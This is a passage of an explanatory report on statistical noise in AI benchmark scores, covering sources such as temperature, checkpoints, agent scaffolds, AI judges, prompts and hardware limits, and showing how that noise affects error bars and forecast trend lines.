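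The Phi-4-reasoning report says that developers strongly recommend temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0 for reasoning models, and that some of these models do not accept zero. A score at temperature zero may therefore describe a model as few people use it. Such scores may not be much steadier either. In the temperature test by Potamitis and colleagues, scores at zero spread about as widely as at 0.7, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that variation also persists at temperature zero in agent tasks.

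### Variation between training checkpoints

Repeating a test measures how much the score of one finished AI model varies. Chance also affects training, and a slightly longer training run could have produced a model with a different score. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Signal and Noise* using checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model.

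Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the score over the final checkpoints, divided by the mean score. To test whether this measure also reflects other randomness in training, they trained 20 more AI models, ten with different random starting values and ten with the training data in a different order. Benchmarks with more variation between checkpoints also had more variation between these models ($R^2$ of 0.82 and 0.86). They define the signal as the largest score gap between any two comparable models, divided by the mean score.

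The ratio of signal to noise helped predict whether a ranking of small AI models would hold for larger ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.63 across benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor. Adding items did not always improve the ratio. A selection of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher ratio than all 57, perhaps partly because of label errors. Ten of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with a measure of the probability the AI model assigned to the correct answer raised the ratio on GSM8K from 1.2 to 7.0.

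Checkpoint noise also limits the accuracy of forecasts. Heineman and colleagues fitted curves to the scores of small AI models and used them to predict the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters. Prediction errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the large model's scores varied more between checkpoints (a correlation of 0.65). Even a perfect curve would have some error, because the final checkpoint's score depends partly on chance. Averaging the scores of the small models' last checkpoints reduced the error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks.

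Forecasters usually see one checkpoint of each released AI model. Repeating the test or adding items would measure that checkpoint more precisely, but the scatter around the trend from luck in training would remain. The size of this scatter is unknown for today's leading models, because the experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, before the further training that turns them into products. Developers who choose the best of several checkpoints for release will also tend to pick a lucky one.

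## Agents, scaffolds and test set-ups, 2025 to 2026

Many newer benchmarks test agents, meaning AI models that work on a task over many steps while a scaffold passes their commands to a computer and returns the results. Tool failures, memory shortages, and time or token limits that end an attempt early can all affect an agent's score. On some benchmarks, the score also depends on a second AI model that plays the user or marks the result. Some of these influences vary from run to run, while others, such as the choice of scaffold, act as fixed offsets.

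### Ten runs of twelve configurations

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured the random part in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, published in February 2026. They tested three open-weight AI models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds: nano-agent, a minimal one they wrote themselves, and R2E-Gym, which has more features. Each model ran at its recommended temperature and at zero. Ten runs of each of the 12 configurations produced 60,000 trajectories, the full records of what the agent and its tools wrote. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

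| AI model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 (0.7) | 23.9 (1.4) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 (1.2) | 22.3 (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 (1.0) | 34.4 (1.5) |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 (1.0) | 19.2 (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 (1.1) | 34.9 (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 (1.6) | 35.4 (1.7) |

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the standard deviation, since rounding differences can still change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

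Runs diverged almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair of runs first differed at the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature zero. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in the Django web framework. Their first 93 tokens were identical, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

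Bjarnason and colleagues argue that small differences compound in this way and that longer tasks will therefore have noisier scores. Their data support the first claim better than the second. Each task ends in a pass or a fail, so the variance of one attempt cannot exceed $p(1-p)$, however long the trajectory is. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If the tasks succeed or fail independently, those figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between runs, close to the observed 1.5. The same calculation for Devstral-2 in nano-agent gives 1.2, against an observed 1.1. The agents' scores were therefore about as noisy as scores on 500 independent questions with the same success rates.

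A standard deviation of 1.5 points is still enough to hide small improvements. Detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These run counts apply only to the same 500 tasks.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026), a study of a multi-agent system for diagnosing rare diseases, shows how easily rerun noise can be mistaken for an effect. The researchers removed one agent at a time and reran the system on 624 patients. The removed agents worked only after another agent had ranked the possible diagnoses, so removing them couldn't affect the ranking. Yet the share of patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first changed by up to 2.4 percentage points, which an unwary reader would have taken as evidence that one of the agents was harmful.

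### Studies that found little noise

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *MM-ToolSandBox*. Their Apple benchmark has 258 tasks in which an agent reads images and operates simulated phone apps. Three complete reruns gave standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6, and the order of the two models did not change.

Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. Pooling the two results gives about 1.0 point, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.8. The estimates are close to the 0.7 to 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. The main difference between the two studies is that Ma and colleagues compare tiers of AI models that are many points apart, while Bjarnason and colleagues are concerned with claimed improvements of 2 or 3 points.

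The amount of noise also depends on the metric. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of AI models operating particle-physics software, repeated its 28 main tasks five times for each of ten locally run models. The standard deviation averaged 1.3 points for the mean score and 0.94 tasks, or 3.4 points, for the number of tasks passed. In 82.5% of model-task pairs, the model passed every time or failed every time. The noise was small compared with the effect the study was designed to measure, but too large to rank models one or two tasks apart.

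### How much reruns can help

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) alongside accuracy. Psychologists and medical researchers use it to assess how reliable a measurement is. For repeated attempts at the same questions it is

$$ICC=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between questions and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between attempts at the same question. An agent that always passes or always fails any given question has an ICC of 1. One with the same chance on every question has an ICC of 0. The design effect for grouped items uses the same kind of correlation, with related items in place of repeated attempts.

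Mustahsan and colleagues collected 64 attempts per question on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks at three levels of difficulty, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which require combining information from several documents. The ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 across the GAIA levels and from 0.496 to 0.735 on FRAMES. The last two columns below follow from the variances they report:

| AI model with web search | Accuracy | ICC | Standard deviation between single runs | Most that reruns can cut from the standard error |
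|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GAIA level 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 4.1 points | 45% |
| GPT-5, GAIA level 3 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 6.0 points | 21% |
| GPT-4o, FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.735 | 3.5 points | 14% |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.496 | 4.2 points | 30% |

The ICC helps testers decide whether to add questions or rerun the same ones. If it is high, most of the error comes from the choice of questions, and reruns help little. Mustahsan and colleagues also treat it as a measure of consistency, and say that testers should trust an accuracy gain only if the ICC also rises. The GAIA results count against this use. On level 3, GPT-5's ICC is twice GPT-4o's, but its scores would vary more from run to run. Its ICC is higher because its variance between questions is about eight times as large. GPT-4o failed nearly every question, so its results could differ little between questions.

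The ICC also depends on the time limit and the number of attempts. An attempt that took more than 120 seconds counted as wrong, so a slow web service could make an AI model look inconsistent. The estimate is too high when there are few attempts, because each question's average score still partly reflects luck. GPT-4o's ICC on level 3 fell from 0.428 with two attempts per question to 0.304 with 64.

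### Luck that a whole run shares

Averaging helps only if the repeats are independent. In *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026), an AI model wrote programs to solve the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and an automated search then tried to improve the programs, sometimes asking the model for help. The researchers ran one configuration eight times with the same starting programs and the same random seed for the search. Scores ranged from 63.3 to 68.3 puzzles solved, counting partial credit, with a standard deviation of 1.86. The differences came from the model's replies during the search.

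Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues split this spread into two parts. About 0.9 puzzles came from chance in the search, which differs between repeats inside a run. The other 1.63 was an offset common to all the repeats in a run ($0.9^2+1.63^2\approx1.86^2$). With $R$ separate runs and $m$ repeats inside each, the standard error is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1.63^2}{R}+\frac{0.9^2}{R\,m}}$$

Three repeats within one run reduce the standard error only from 1.86 to 1.71, and even unlimited repeats would leave it at 1.63. Three separate runs with one repeat each reduce it to 1.07.

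An offset this large could come from independent luck on individual puzzles, without every puzzle moving in the same direction, as long as all the repeats inside a run share that luck. Only 23 of the 120 puzzles changed score between the runs, and the number of heads in 23 independent coin tosses has a standard deviation of 2.4.

Reusing the starting programs can hide even more of the error. In a version of the experiment with only two starting programs per puzzle and no later calls to the AI model, the standard deviation was 0.19 puzzles across four repeats from the same programs and 2.24 across three fresh sets of starting programs. An error bar based on the first figure would have been about ten times too short. When the researchers compared the search with plain sampling, they started both methods from the same programs, so luck in the starting programs largely cancelled out.

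### When an AI model marks the work

An AI judge can add both random error and an offset, and Ma and colleagues measured the two separately. For the random error, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet mark the same trajectories three times. The scores had standard deviations of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. The two models tied at 41.5% on the first marking, but GPT-5.4 led by 3 points on the second, so judge noise can matter when models have close scores. For Kimi, the judge's spread was larger than the 0.70 points from complete reruns, even though the reruns presumably included fresh marking too. This again suggests that estimates from three runs are rough.

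Changing the judge had a much larger effect. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 48.8% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, 53.5% with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 58.5% with Qwen 3.5-397B. The models' ranking hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. But the Qwen judge scored Qwen models 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, and other models only 1.3 points higher. In a check of 100 trajectories, human experts passed 44% and the Sonnet judge passed 34%, so the published scores are probably too low.

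Judge-marked benchmarks can be far less stable. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same set-up 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a test of agents that choose among many online tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a spread of 18.9 points that reflects randomness in both the agent and the judge. They found that the marking criteria could change between evaluations. The judge in *MM-ToolSandBox*, by contrast, always applied the same five criteria. Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend having ordinary software check facts, such as whether a file exists, and using an AI judge only for qualities that software can't check.

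### Memory limits, time limits and providers

The computer an agent works on affects its test results. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026), Segato, of Anthropic, ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different limits on processing power and memory. When the software stopped any task that exceeded the recommended resources, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the limits cut this to 2.1%, and removing them cut it to 0.5%.

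The average score was 6 points higher without limits than with the strictest ones. Tripling the limits mostly prevented accidental crashes and didn't change the score by more than chance would. Removing them raised it by nearly 4 more points, partly because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing large software packages, which fails under a tight limit, although a program written from scratch would work. A memory limit can therefore favour one model's approach over another's. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Segato advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the testers document and match their set-ups.

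The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used this method to set the time limits for version 4.0, and gave every task eight hours. Leading models now rarely run out of time. The maintainers also adopted a rule that changes to the tasks or the agent's environment require new runs, while changes to the marking require regrading old ones. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but left the agents' ranking almost unchanged. A forecaster who combined old and new scores into one series would mistake this increase for progress in capability.

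Providers, the companies that host AI models, are another source of error. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs each, and found that every model's score differed between providers. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and others cut answers short. One did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss from OpenRouter, which relayed the requests, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. Epoch AI counted technical errors as wrong answers in this experiment, but it normally avoids doing so in its published results.

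The software connection to the provider can also affect scores. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between its own interface and the standard one. Epoch AI also found that providers served a recent model, GLM-4.6, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Evaluators want to test new models immediately, so early scores may be too low, which would make the end of a trend line look too flat.

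### Large and small scaffold effects

Bjarnason and colleagues also found a large scaffold effect. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a gap about 20 times the run-to-run standard deviation. The other two AI models, at their recommended temperatures, scored higher in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent. Devstral-2 therefore led DeepSWE-preview by 32 points in nano-agent but by only half a point in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE's developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, and R2E-Gym allowed 100 tool calls where nano-agent allowed 500, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause. With five attempts per task at temperature zero, Devstral-2 solved about 60% of tasks at least once in R2E-Gym, so it seems to have been able to solve many of them in that scaffold, but not reliably.

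*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the scaffold ("harness") often matters more than which leading AI model is used. On SWE-Bench Pro, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% there and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The paper also cites a public leaderboard where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another. But the argument covers only models of similar ability, which keeps the differences between them small, and the SWE-Bench Pro comparison changes the scaffold for only one model.

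Other experiments found smaller effects. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 Terminal-Bench Pro tasks. Each model's pass rate differed by at most 8 points (four tasks) between scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. Under a tight token budget, that difference in token use could lead to a difference in score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on tau-bench fell from 67% to 40% when the scaffold changed, and that the ranking of three models also changed. The test used one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so the fall is four tasks, and some of the changes in ranking depend on a single task.

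The size of the effect therefore seems to depend on how well a scaffold suits the model. A forecaster can't correct for it by subtracting one number per scaffold, because the same scaffold can help one model and hurt another.

### The best scaffold or a standard one

Epoch AI recommends comparing AI models in a standard scaffold, such as the simple mini-SWE-agent, and measuring the best that AI can do with leading products such as Claude Code. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) takes the first approach in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, running every model in the same command-line scaffold and documenting the hardware. Terminal-Bench lists each score under a combination of model and scaffold.

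Using a standard scaffold removes one source of variation from a trend, but the scaffold can still favour some models over others. A forecaster who had only the R2E-Gym results would think Devstral-2 is barely better than DeepSWE-preview. Using the best scaffold for each AI model avoids this, but some of the measured progress will then come from better scaffolds. Developers also put more effort into tuning scaffolds for some models than for others.

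Picking the best result also biases the score upward. If five scaffolds are equally good and single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of five scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold with one set of runs and reporting its score from a new set.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept using a single disclosed scaffold, but also propose testing several models in several scaffolds and reporting how often the ranking changes. For a trend over years, the most useful approach would be to keep one scaffold throughout and rerun some older models whenever a new scaffold is introduced. The overlap would show how much of a jump in scores came from the scaffold and whether all the models gained equally.

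## Dividing the total error among its sources, 2025 to 2026

Most experiments on benchmark noise change one thing at a time, such as the prompt, the judge or the scaffold. To put an accurate error bar on a score, a tester needs to know how large each source of error is and how the sources combine. Educational testing has a method for this called generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. Song, Lee and Jiao used it in 2025 to study AI models that mark student essays, and in April 2026 Messing applied it to AI evaluations more broadly.

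### How the method works

Suppose several examiners mark every student's answer to every exam question. The marks vary because students differ in ability, questions in difficulty and examiners in strictness. They also vary because of interactions, such as when one examiner is unusually harsh on one question. Generalizability theory gives each source and each interaction its own variance component. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI models, describes the two stages of the analysis. A G-study estimates the components from data. A D-study then uses them to predict the error of a different design, such as one with more questions and fewer examiners.

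For one AI model tested on $n$ items with $V$ prompts, and $K$ answers to each item under each prompt, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{prompt}}}{nV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nVK}$$

This is a shortened version of Messing's formula, which also has terms for temperature. Zhang and colleagues' formula for repeated answers is the special case in which the prompt makes no difference. The second term does not contain $n$, so adding items does not reduce the error that comes from giving every item the same prompt.

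A tester can estimate the prompt component by taking the variance of the average scores across prompts and subtracting the part due to chance. Suppose 500 items get one answer each under every prompt, and the interaction and run-to-run components add up to 0.17. Chance alone gives the averages a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.17/500}$, or 1.8 points. If the observed standard deviation is 2.7 points, the prompts account for about 2.0 points ($2.7^2-1.8^2\approx2.0^2$).

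A G-study needs repeated answers for each item and prompt, because with only one the tester can't separate the interaction between item and prompt from chance. Each repeat must also be newly generated. When Anand (2026) first asked AI judges to mark the same answers again for *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 99.8% of the repeats were stored copies of earlier replies, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

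### Why more data can make an interval worse

Suppose the choice of prompt contributes 2 points of error to a score and the choice of items contributes 1 point. The total standard error is $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}$, or 2.24 points. A tester who counts only the item error reports a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.96 points. This interval extends 0.88 total standard errors on each side, so it contains the true value about 62% of the time.

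| Design | Item error | Prompt error | Total error | Coverage of an interval based on item error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original items, one prompt | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.24 | 62% |
| Four times the items, one prompt | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.06 | 37% |
| Original items, four prompts | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 83% |

The last two designs need the same number of answers. Adding items barely reduces the total error but halves the width of the reported interval, so the interval misses the true value more often.

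Such a prompt component is easy to overlook. For an AI model that scores 70%, a single answer has a variance of 0.21, and averaging over about 2,100 items gives an item error of 1 point, or a variance of 0.0001. A prompt effect of 2 points adds a variance of 0.0004, which is 0.2% of the variance of a single answer but 80% of the variance of the score.

The example is about one AI model's score. When two models get the same prompt, the prompt adds error to the comparison only to the extent that it affects their scores differently.

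Messing showed the loss of coverage on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI models' answers. Three AI judges each marked every match using five prompts. He treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value and checked how often an interval from a single judge and prompt contained it. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000. If each match is either a win or a loss, an offset with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points would explain the drop.

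Intervals that included judge and prompt error contained the true value at least 95% of the time. This was an easy test, because these intervals allow for new judges and prompts, while the true value was an average over the same 15 combinations. How much the ordinary interval undercovers also depends on the benchmark. On MMLU, where prompts mattered little, its coverage was too low only at the two smallest budgets, at 91% and 93%.

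### What Messing found

Messing ran every item repeatedly under every combination of prompt, temperature and AI model, then fitted a statistical model with a term for each source of error. The largest source differed between benchmarks.

On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, about 44% of the variance came from judges disagreeing about particular items. In the paper's worked example, with 141 items and three judges, doubling the items would cut the variance of the score by 39%. Using one judge instead of three would roughly double that variance, and adding five more repeats would barely change it. On MMLU, with 200 items and four prompts, the items accounted for about 80% of the variance of the score and the prompts for 2.7%.

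For Terminal-Bench 2.0, he reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 AI models in six scaffolds. The published intervals reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard. When task and scaffold error are included, all 16 pairs overlap. Each model's score shifts by about 3.5 points depending on how well the scaffold suits it. If these shifts are independent, the gap between two models shifts by about $3.5\sqrt2$, or 4.9 points. Showing that one model is better in scaffolds generally, and not just in the one tested, would therefore require a gap of nearly 10 points in a single shared scaffold, even with unlimited tasks.

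The components also predict how much a developer can gain by testing many versions and publishing the best score. The best score among 27 equally good versions will be about two standard deviations too high on average. Messing chose 27 because it is the number of private Llama 4 variants tested on Chatbot Arena before the model's launch. On his sample of matches, he estimates that the gain would be 56 Elo points (the site's rating scale) if a single AI judge with one prompt replaced the human voters, and 32 if the scores were averaged over three judges and five prompts.

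### Judges that favour particular systems

Messing notes that his method does not capture interactions between the AI model being tested and the judge. Anand measured these using 350,000 judgments, most of them on 42 systems, each an AI model with a particular prompt setup. Nine AI judges scored the systems' answers. When two systems are compared, the variance from this interaction is divided by the number of judges but not by the number of items. If a judge prefers one system's style, adding items will only measure that preference more precisely.

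On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions, Anand estimates that the smallest difference one judge can detect is 0.63 points on a five-point scale with 30 items and 0.54 with 80. Extrapolating from those two figures gives a limit of nearly 0.5 even with unlimited items. He also collected 17 improvements that published papers claimed on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points on the same scale, and all were below the detectable difference.

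The 17 claims can still be true, because a system can be better according to one named judge without being better according to judges in general. The limit also depends on the scoring instructions and on which judges are included. Anand defines reliability as the share of variance in the average scores that comes from real differences between systems. With 30 items, reaching a reliability of 0.8 took 25 judges when he drew them from all nine, including a deliberately weak one, and five when he drew them from the six current ones. In a separate comparison on matched data, switching from his general instructions to MT-Bench's own reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to three.

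In a smaller experiment with about a dozen systems, asking judges which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score, almost eliminated the interaction. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so testers need to run both orders.

### A different prompt for every item

Running the whole benchmark under many prompts takes a lot of compute. In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead propose randomly choosing the solved examples, task description, prompt format and answer-option labels separately for each item.

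When all items share a prompt, their errors are correlated, as they are for questions about the same passage in a reading test, except that the whole benchmark forms one group. An AI model that handles the prompt badly scores slightly lower on many items at once. If each item has a different prompt, the effects of prompts the model handles well and badly largely cancel within a single run.

In the coverage example, giving each of the 2,100 items its own prompt would cut the prompt error from 2 points to 0.04. The total error would fall from 2.24 points to about 1.0 without collecting more answers. This requires a large pool of prompts, since splitting the items among only four prompts would leave a prompt error of 1 point. When two AI models are compared, both should get the same prompt on each item to keep the benefit of pairing.

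Li and colleagues needed about three runs to reduce the standard deviation of the average to 2 points, compared with about 6.5 runs when they varied one setting per run and kept it the same for all items. Some of this reduction in runs came from varying several settings at once, which also helped without randomising by item. They also estimated the probability that the better of two AI models scores lower, averaged over a range of true gaps. With all four settings randomised, this probability fell by 12% on MMLU-Pro and 32% on Winogrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. They tested four open-weight models with 100 items per task set, so the reductions may differ on current benchmarks.

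### Dividing a test budget

The formula for the variance of a score also shows where extra answers help most. Suppose an AI model scores 70%, and the variance of a single answer is 0.04 from items, 0.05 from the interaction between items and prompts, and 0.12 from run-to-run variation. As before, the prompt itself adds an error of 2 points.

| Design | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one prompt, one run | 500 | 2.9 points |
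| 500 items, a different prompt for each | 500 | 2.1 |
| 500 items, one prompt, four runs | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 items, one prompt | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| 500 items, the same four prompts for all | 2,000 | 1.6 |
| 500 items, four new prompts for each | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 items, a different prompt for each | 2,000 | 1.0 |

With these components, 500 answers with varied prompts are more informative than 2,000 answers with one prompt. Repeating an item under the same prompt reduces only the run-to-run part of the error, while using a new prompt also reduces the prompt and interaction parts. If both cost the same, a new prompt is better for any claim that goes beyond one prompt. New items are better still, but someone has to write and check them.

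Messing advises measuring the error components in a pilot before spending the main budget, and suggests using at least 30 items, three prompts and five repeats, or about 450 answers. Using the projections to allocate the answers roughly halved the error on MMLU at larger budgets. When AI judges graded the answers, averaging over several judges reduced the variance more than any other single change.

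### How far to trust the components

One objection is that nobody draws prompts at random from a defined population. Messing limits the population to prompts with the same instructions, output format and kind of reasoning. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) defines it more broadly, as commonly used prompting strategies, and treats three of them, including step-by-step reasoning, as a sample. The amount of error attributed to prompts can differ greatly between the two definitions, even for the same AI model.

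Messing's MMLU results show how much the definition matters. He excluded a fifth prompt that did not tell the AI models to answer with a letter, because the software cut off many of the responses. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion makes sense for a tester who checks the output format first, but the larger figure better reflects the risk of using an unchecked prompt. The remaining prompts may also understate the variation, because one AI model wrote the paraphrases and different people would probably have written more varied ones. The objection is a good reason to state which prompts the error bar covers, but not to leave out prompt error, because that amounts to assuming a population of one prompt.

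Components measured on one AI model may also be wrong for another. On a code benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found intraclass correlations from 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the AI model. Unlimited reruns could therefore cut the standard error by 23% for the model with the lowest correlation, but by only 3% for the one with the highest. In a simulation, Messing used components from a noisy, cheap AI model to predict the error of a steadier frontier model, and the predictions were off by 127% to 154%. Predictions in the other direction were off by 55% to 59%. But the design change that looked most useful was the wrong choice in only 9% to 13% of cases. Components borrowed from another model can therefore help a tester decide what to add to a design, but they are too inaccurate for an error bar.

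The third objection is that a few prompts or judges give a very poor estimate of a variance. If prompt effects follow a normal distribution and the measured standard deviation is 2 points, the 95% interval for the true one is:

| Prompts tested | True standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 to 12.6 points |
| 5 | 1.2 to 5.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| 20 | 1.5 to 2.9 |

Messing reports that three prompts are enough to keep the bias of the estimated variance below 4%. But bias describes the average over many pilots, and a tester usually runs only one. If prompts cause nearly all of the error, an interval of 1.96 estimated standard errors from three prompts covers the true value about 81% of the time instead of 95%. Replacing 1.96 with 4.3, the value from Student's t-distribution, corrects the coverage but makes the interval more than twice as wide. Bayesian methods can narrow it by adding outside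 information about plausible prompt effects.

Giving every item its own prompt largely avoids the problem. Differences between prompts then show up as differences between items, so the ordinary standard error includes them and the tester doesn't need to estimate the prompt component.

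## What happens to a trend line when its scores are treated as exact

Forecasters rarely see estimates of these error components. A typical trend study reduces each AI model to one number, plots the numbers against release dates and fits a line. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives each AI model a single time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) and finds that the horizons of the best AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a line to the capability scores of AI models that were state of the art at release and extends it to October 2028 at 0.55 units a year.

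Other researchers reuse METR's time-horizon estimates without their error bars. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) selected the 10 AI models with "gpt" in their names from METR's 32 and fitted a line to the logarithms of their time horizons by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to METR's estimates and projected a plateau in the near future.

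The second paper judged its curves by how closely they matched the points used to fit them, but a close match is weak evidence for a plateau. An S-curve that has reached a fifth of its ceiling is only 20% below the exponential curve it began on. The error in a single time horizon can be much larger. METR's estimate for o3 is 91 minutes, with an interval from 46 to 163.

### What noise does to a slope

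For scores $y_i$ and release dates $t_i$, the least-squares slope is

$$b=\frac{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)\,y_i}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}$$

The slope of a linear trend is a weighted sum of the scores, with negative weights for early AI models and positive weights for late ones. If the errors in the scores average zero, so does the error in the slope. Noise in the outcome makes a linear slope less precise but doesn't bias it. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, describes this as a classic result.

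The weights also add up to zero, which is why an offset that is constant on the fitted scale cancels out of the slope.

If each score has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the slope's standard error is

$$SE(b)=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

Errors that the AI models share make the slope more certain than this formula suggests. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the slope's standard error is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has shared errors of this kind. It measures how well AI models design machine-learning experiments, using a "compute multiplier" that compares the computing time a human expert and an AI model need to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Most of this uncertainty comes from using only eight tasks, and a different set of tasks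 would tend to move all the models' multipliers together. Jaffe and Sherburn are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one multiplier.

Hausman also lists cases where noise does cause bias. One is error in the horizontal variable, which flattens the slope. Release dates have almost no error, but Jaffe and Sherburn also plot their multipliers against Epoch AI's capabilities index, which has some. If the true index values had a standard deviation of 4 points and independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the slope would be a fifth too shallow, since $4^2/(4^2+2^2)=0.8$. Misclassified outcomes also bias logistic regression, so errors in answer keys can distort a statistical model fitted to individual right-or-wrong marks.

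### The error in logits

A small change in a score $p$ changes its logit by $1/(p(1-p))$ times as much. Multiplying the ordinary standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ by this factor gives the standard error in logits:

$$SE_{\text{logit}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

| Score | 500 items | 198 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.21 | 0.33 |

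A score's error is largest at 50% when measured in percentage points, but smallest there when measured in logits. On an ageing benchmark, the newest AI models usually have the highest scores and therefore the largest errors in logits. A claim about recent acceleration depends on those scores.

### Eight AI models, three months apart

Suppose a developer releases eight AI models three months apart, and each score has an independent error of 0.25 logits. That is about 5 percentage points at a score of 70%, or the sampling error of a score of 91% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. Suppose also that the fitted slope is 1 logit a year. Its uncertainty depends heavily on how many of the AI models the forecaster uses:

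| AI models in the fit | Standard error of the yearly slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| last 3 | 0.71 | −0.4 to 2.4 |
| last 4 | 0.45 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| last 5 | 0.32 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| all 8 | 0.15 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| 16, if the series continues | 0.05 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

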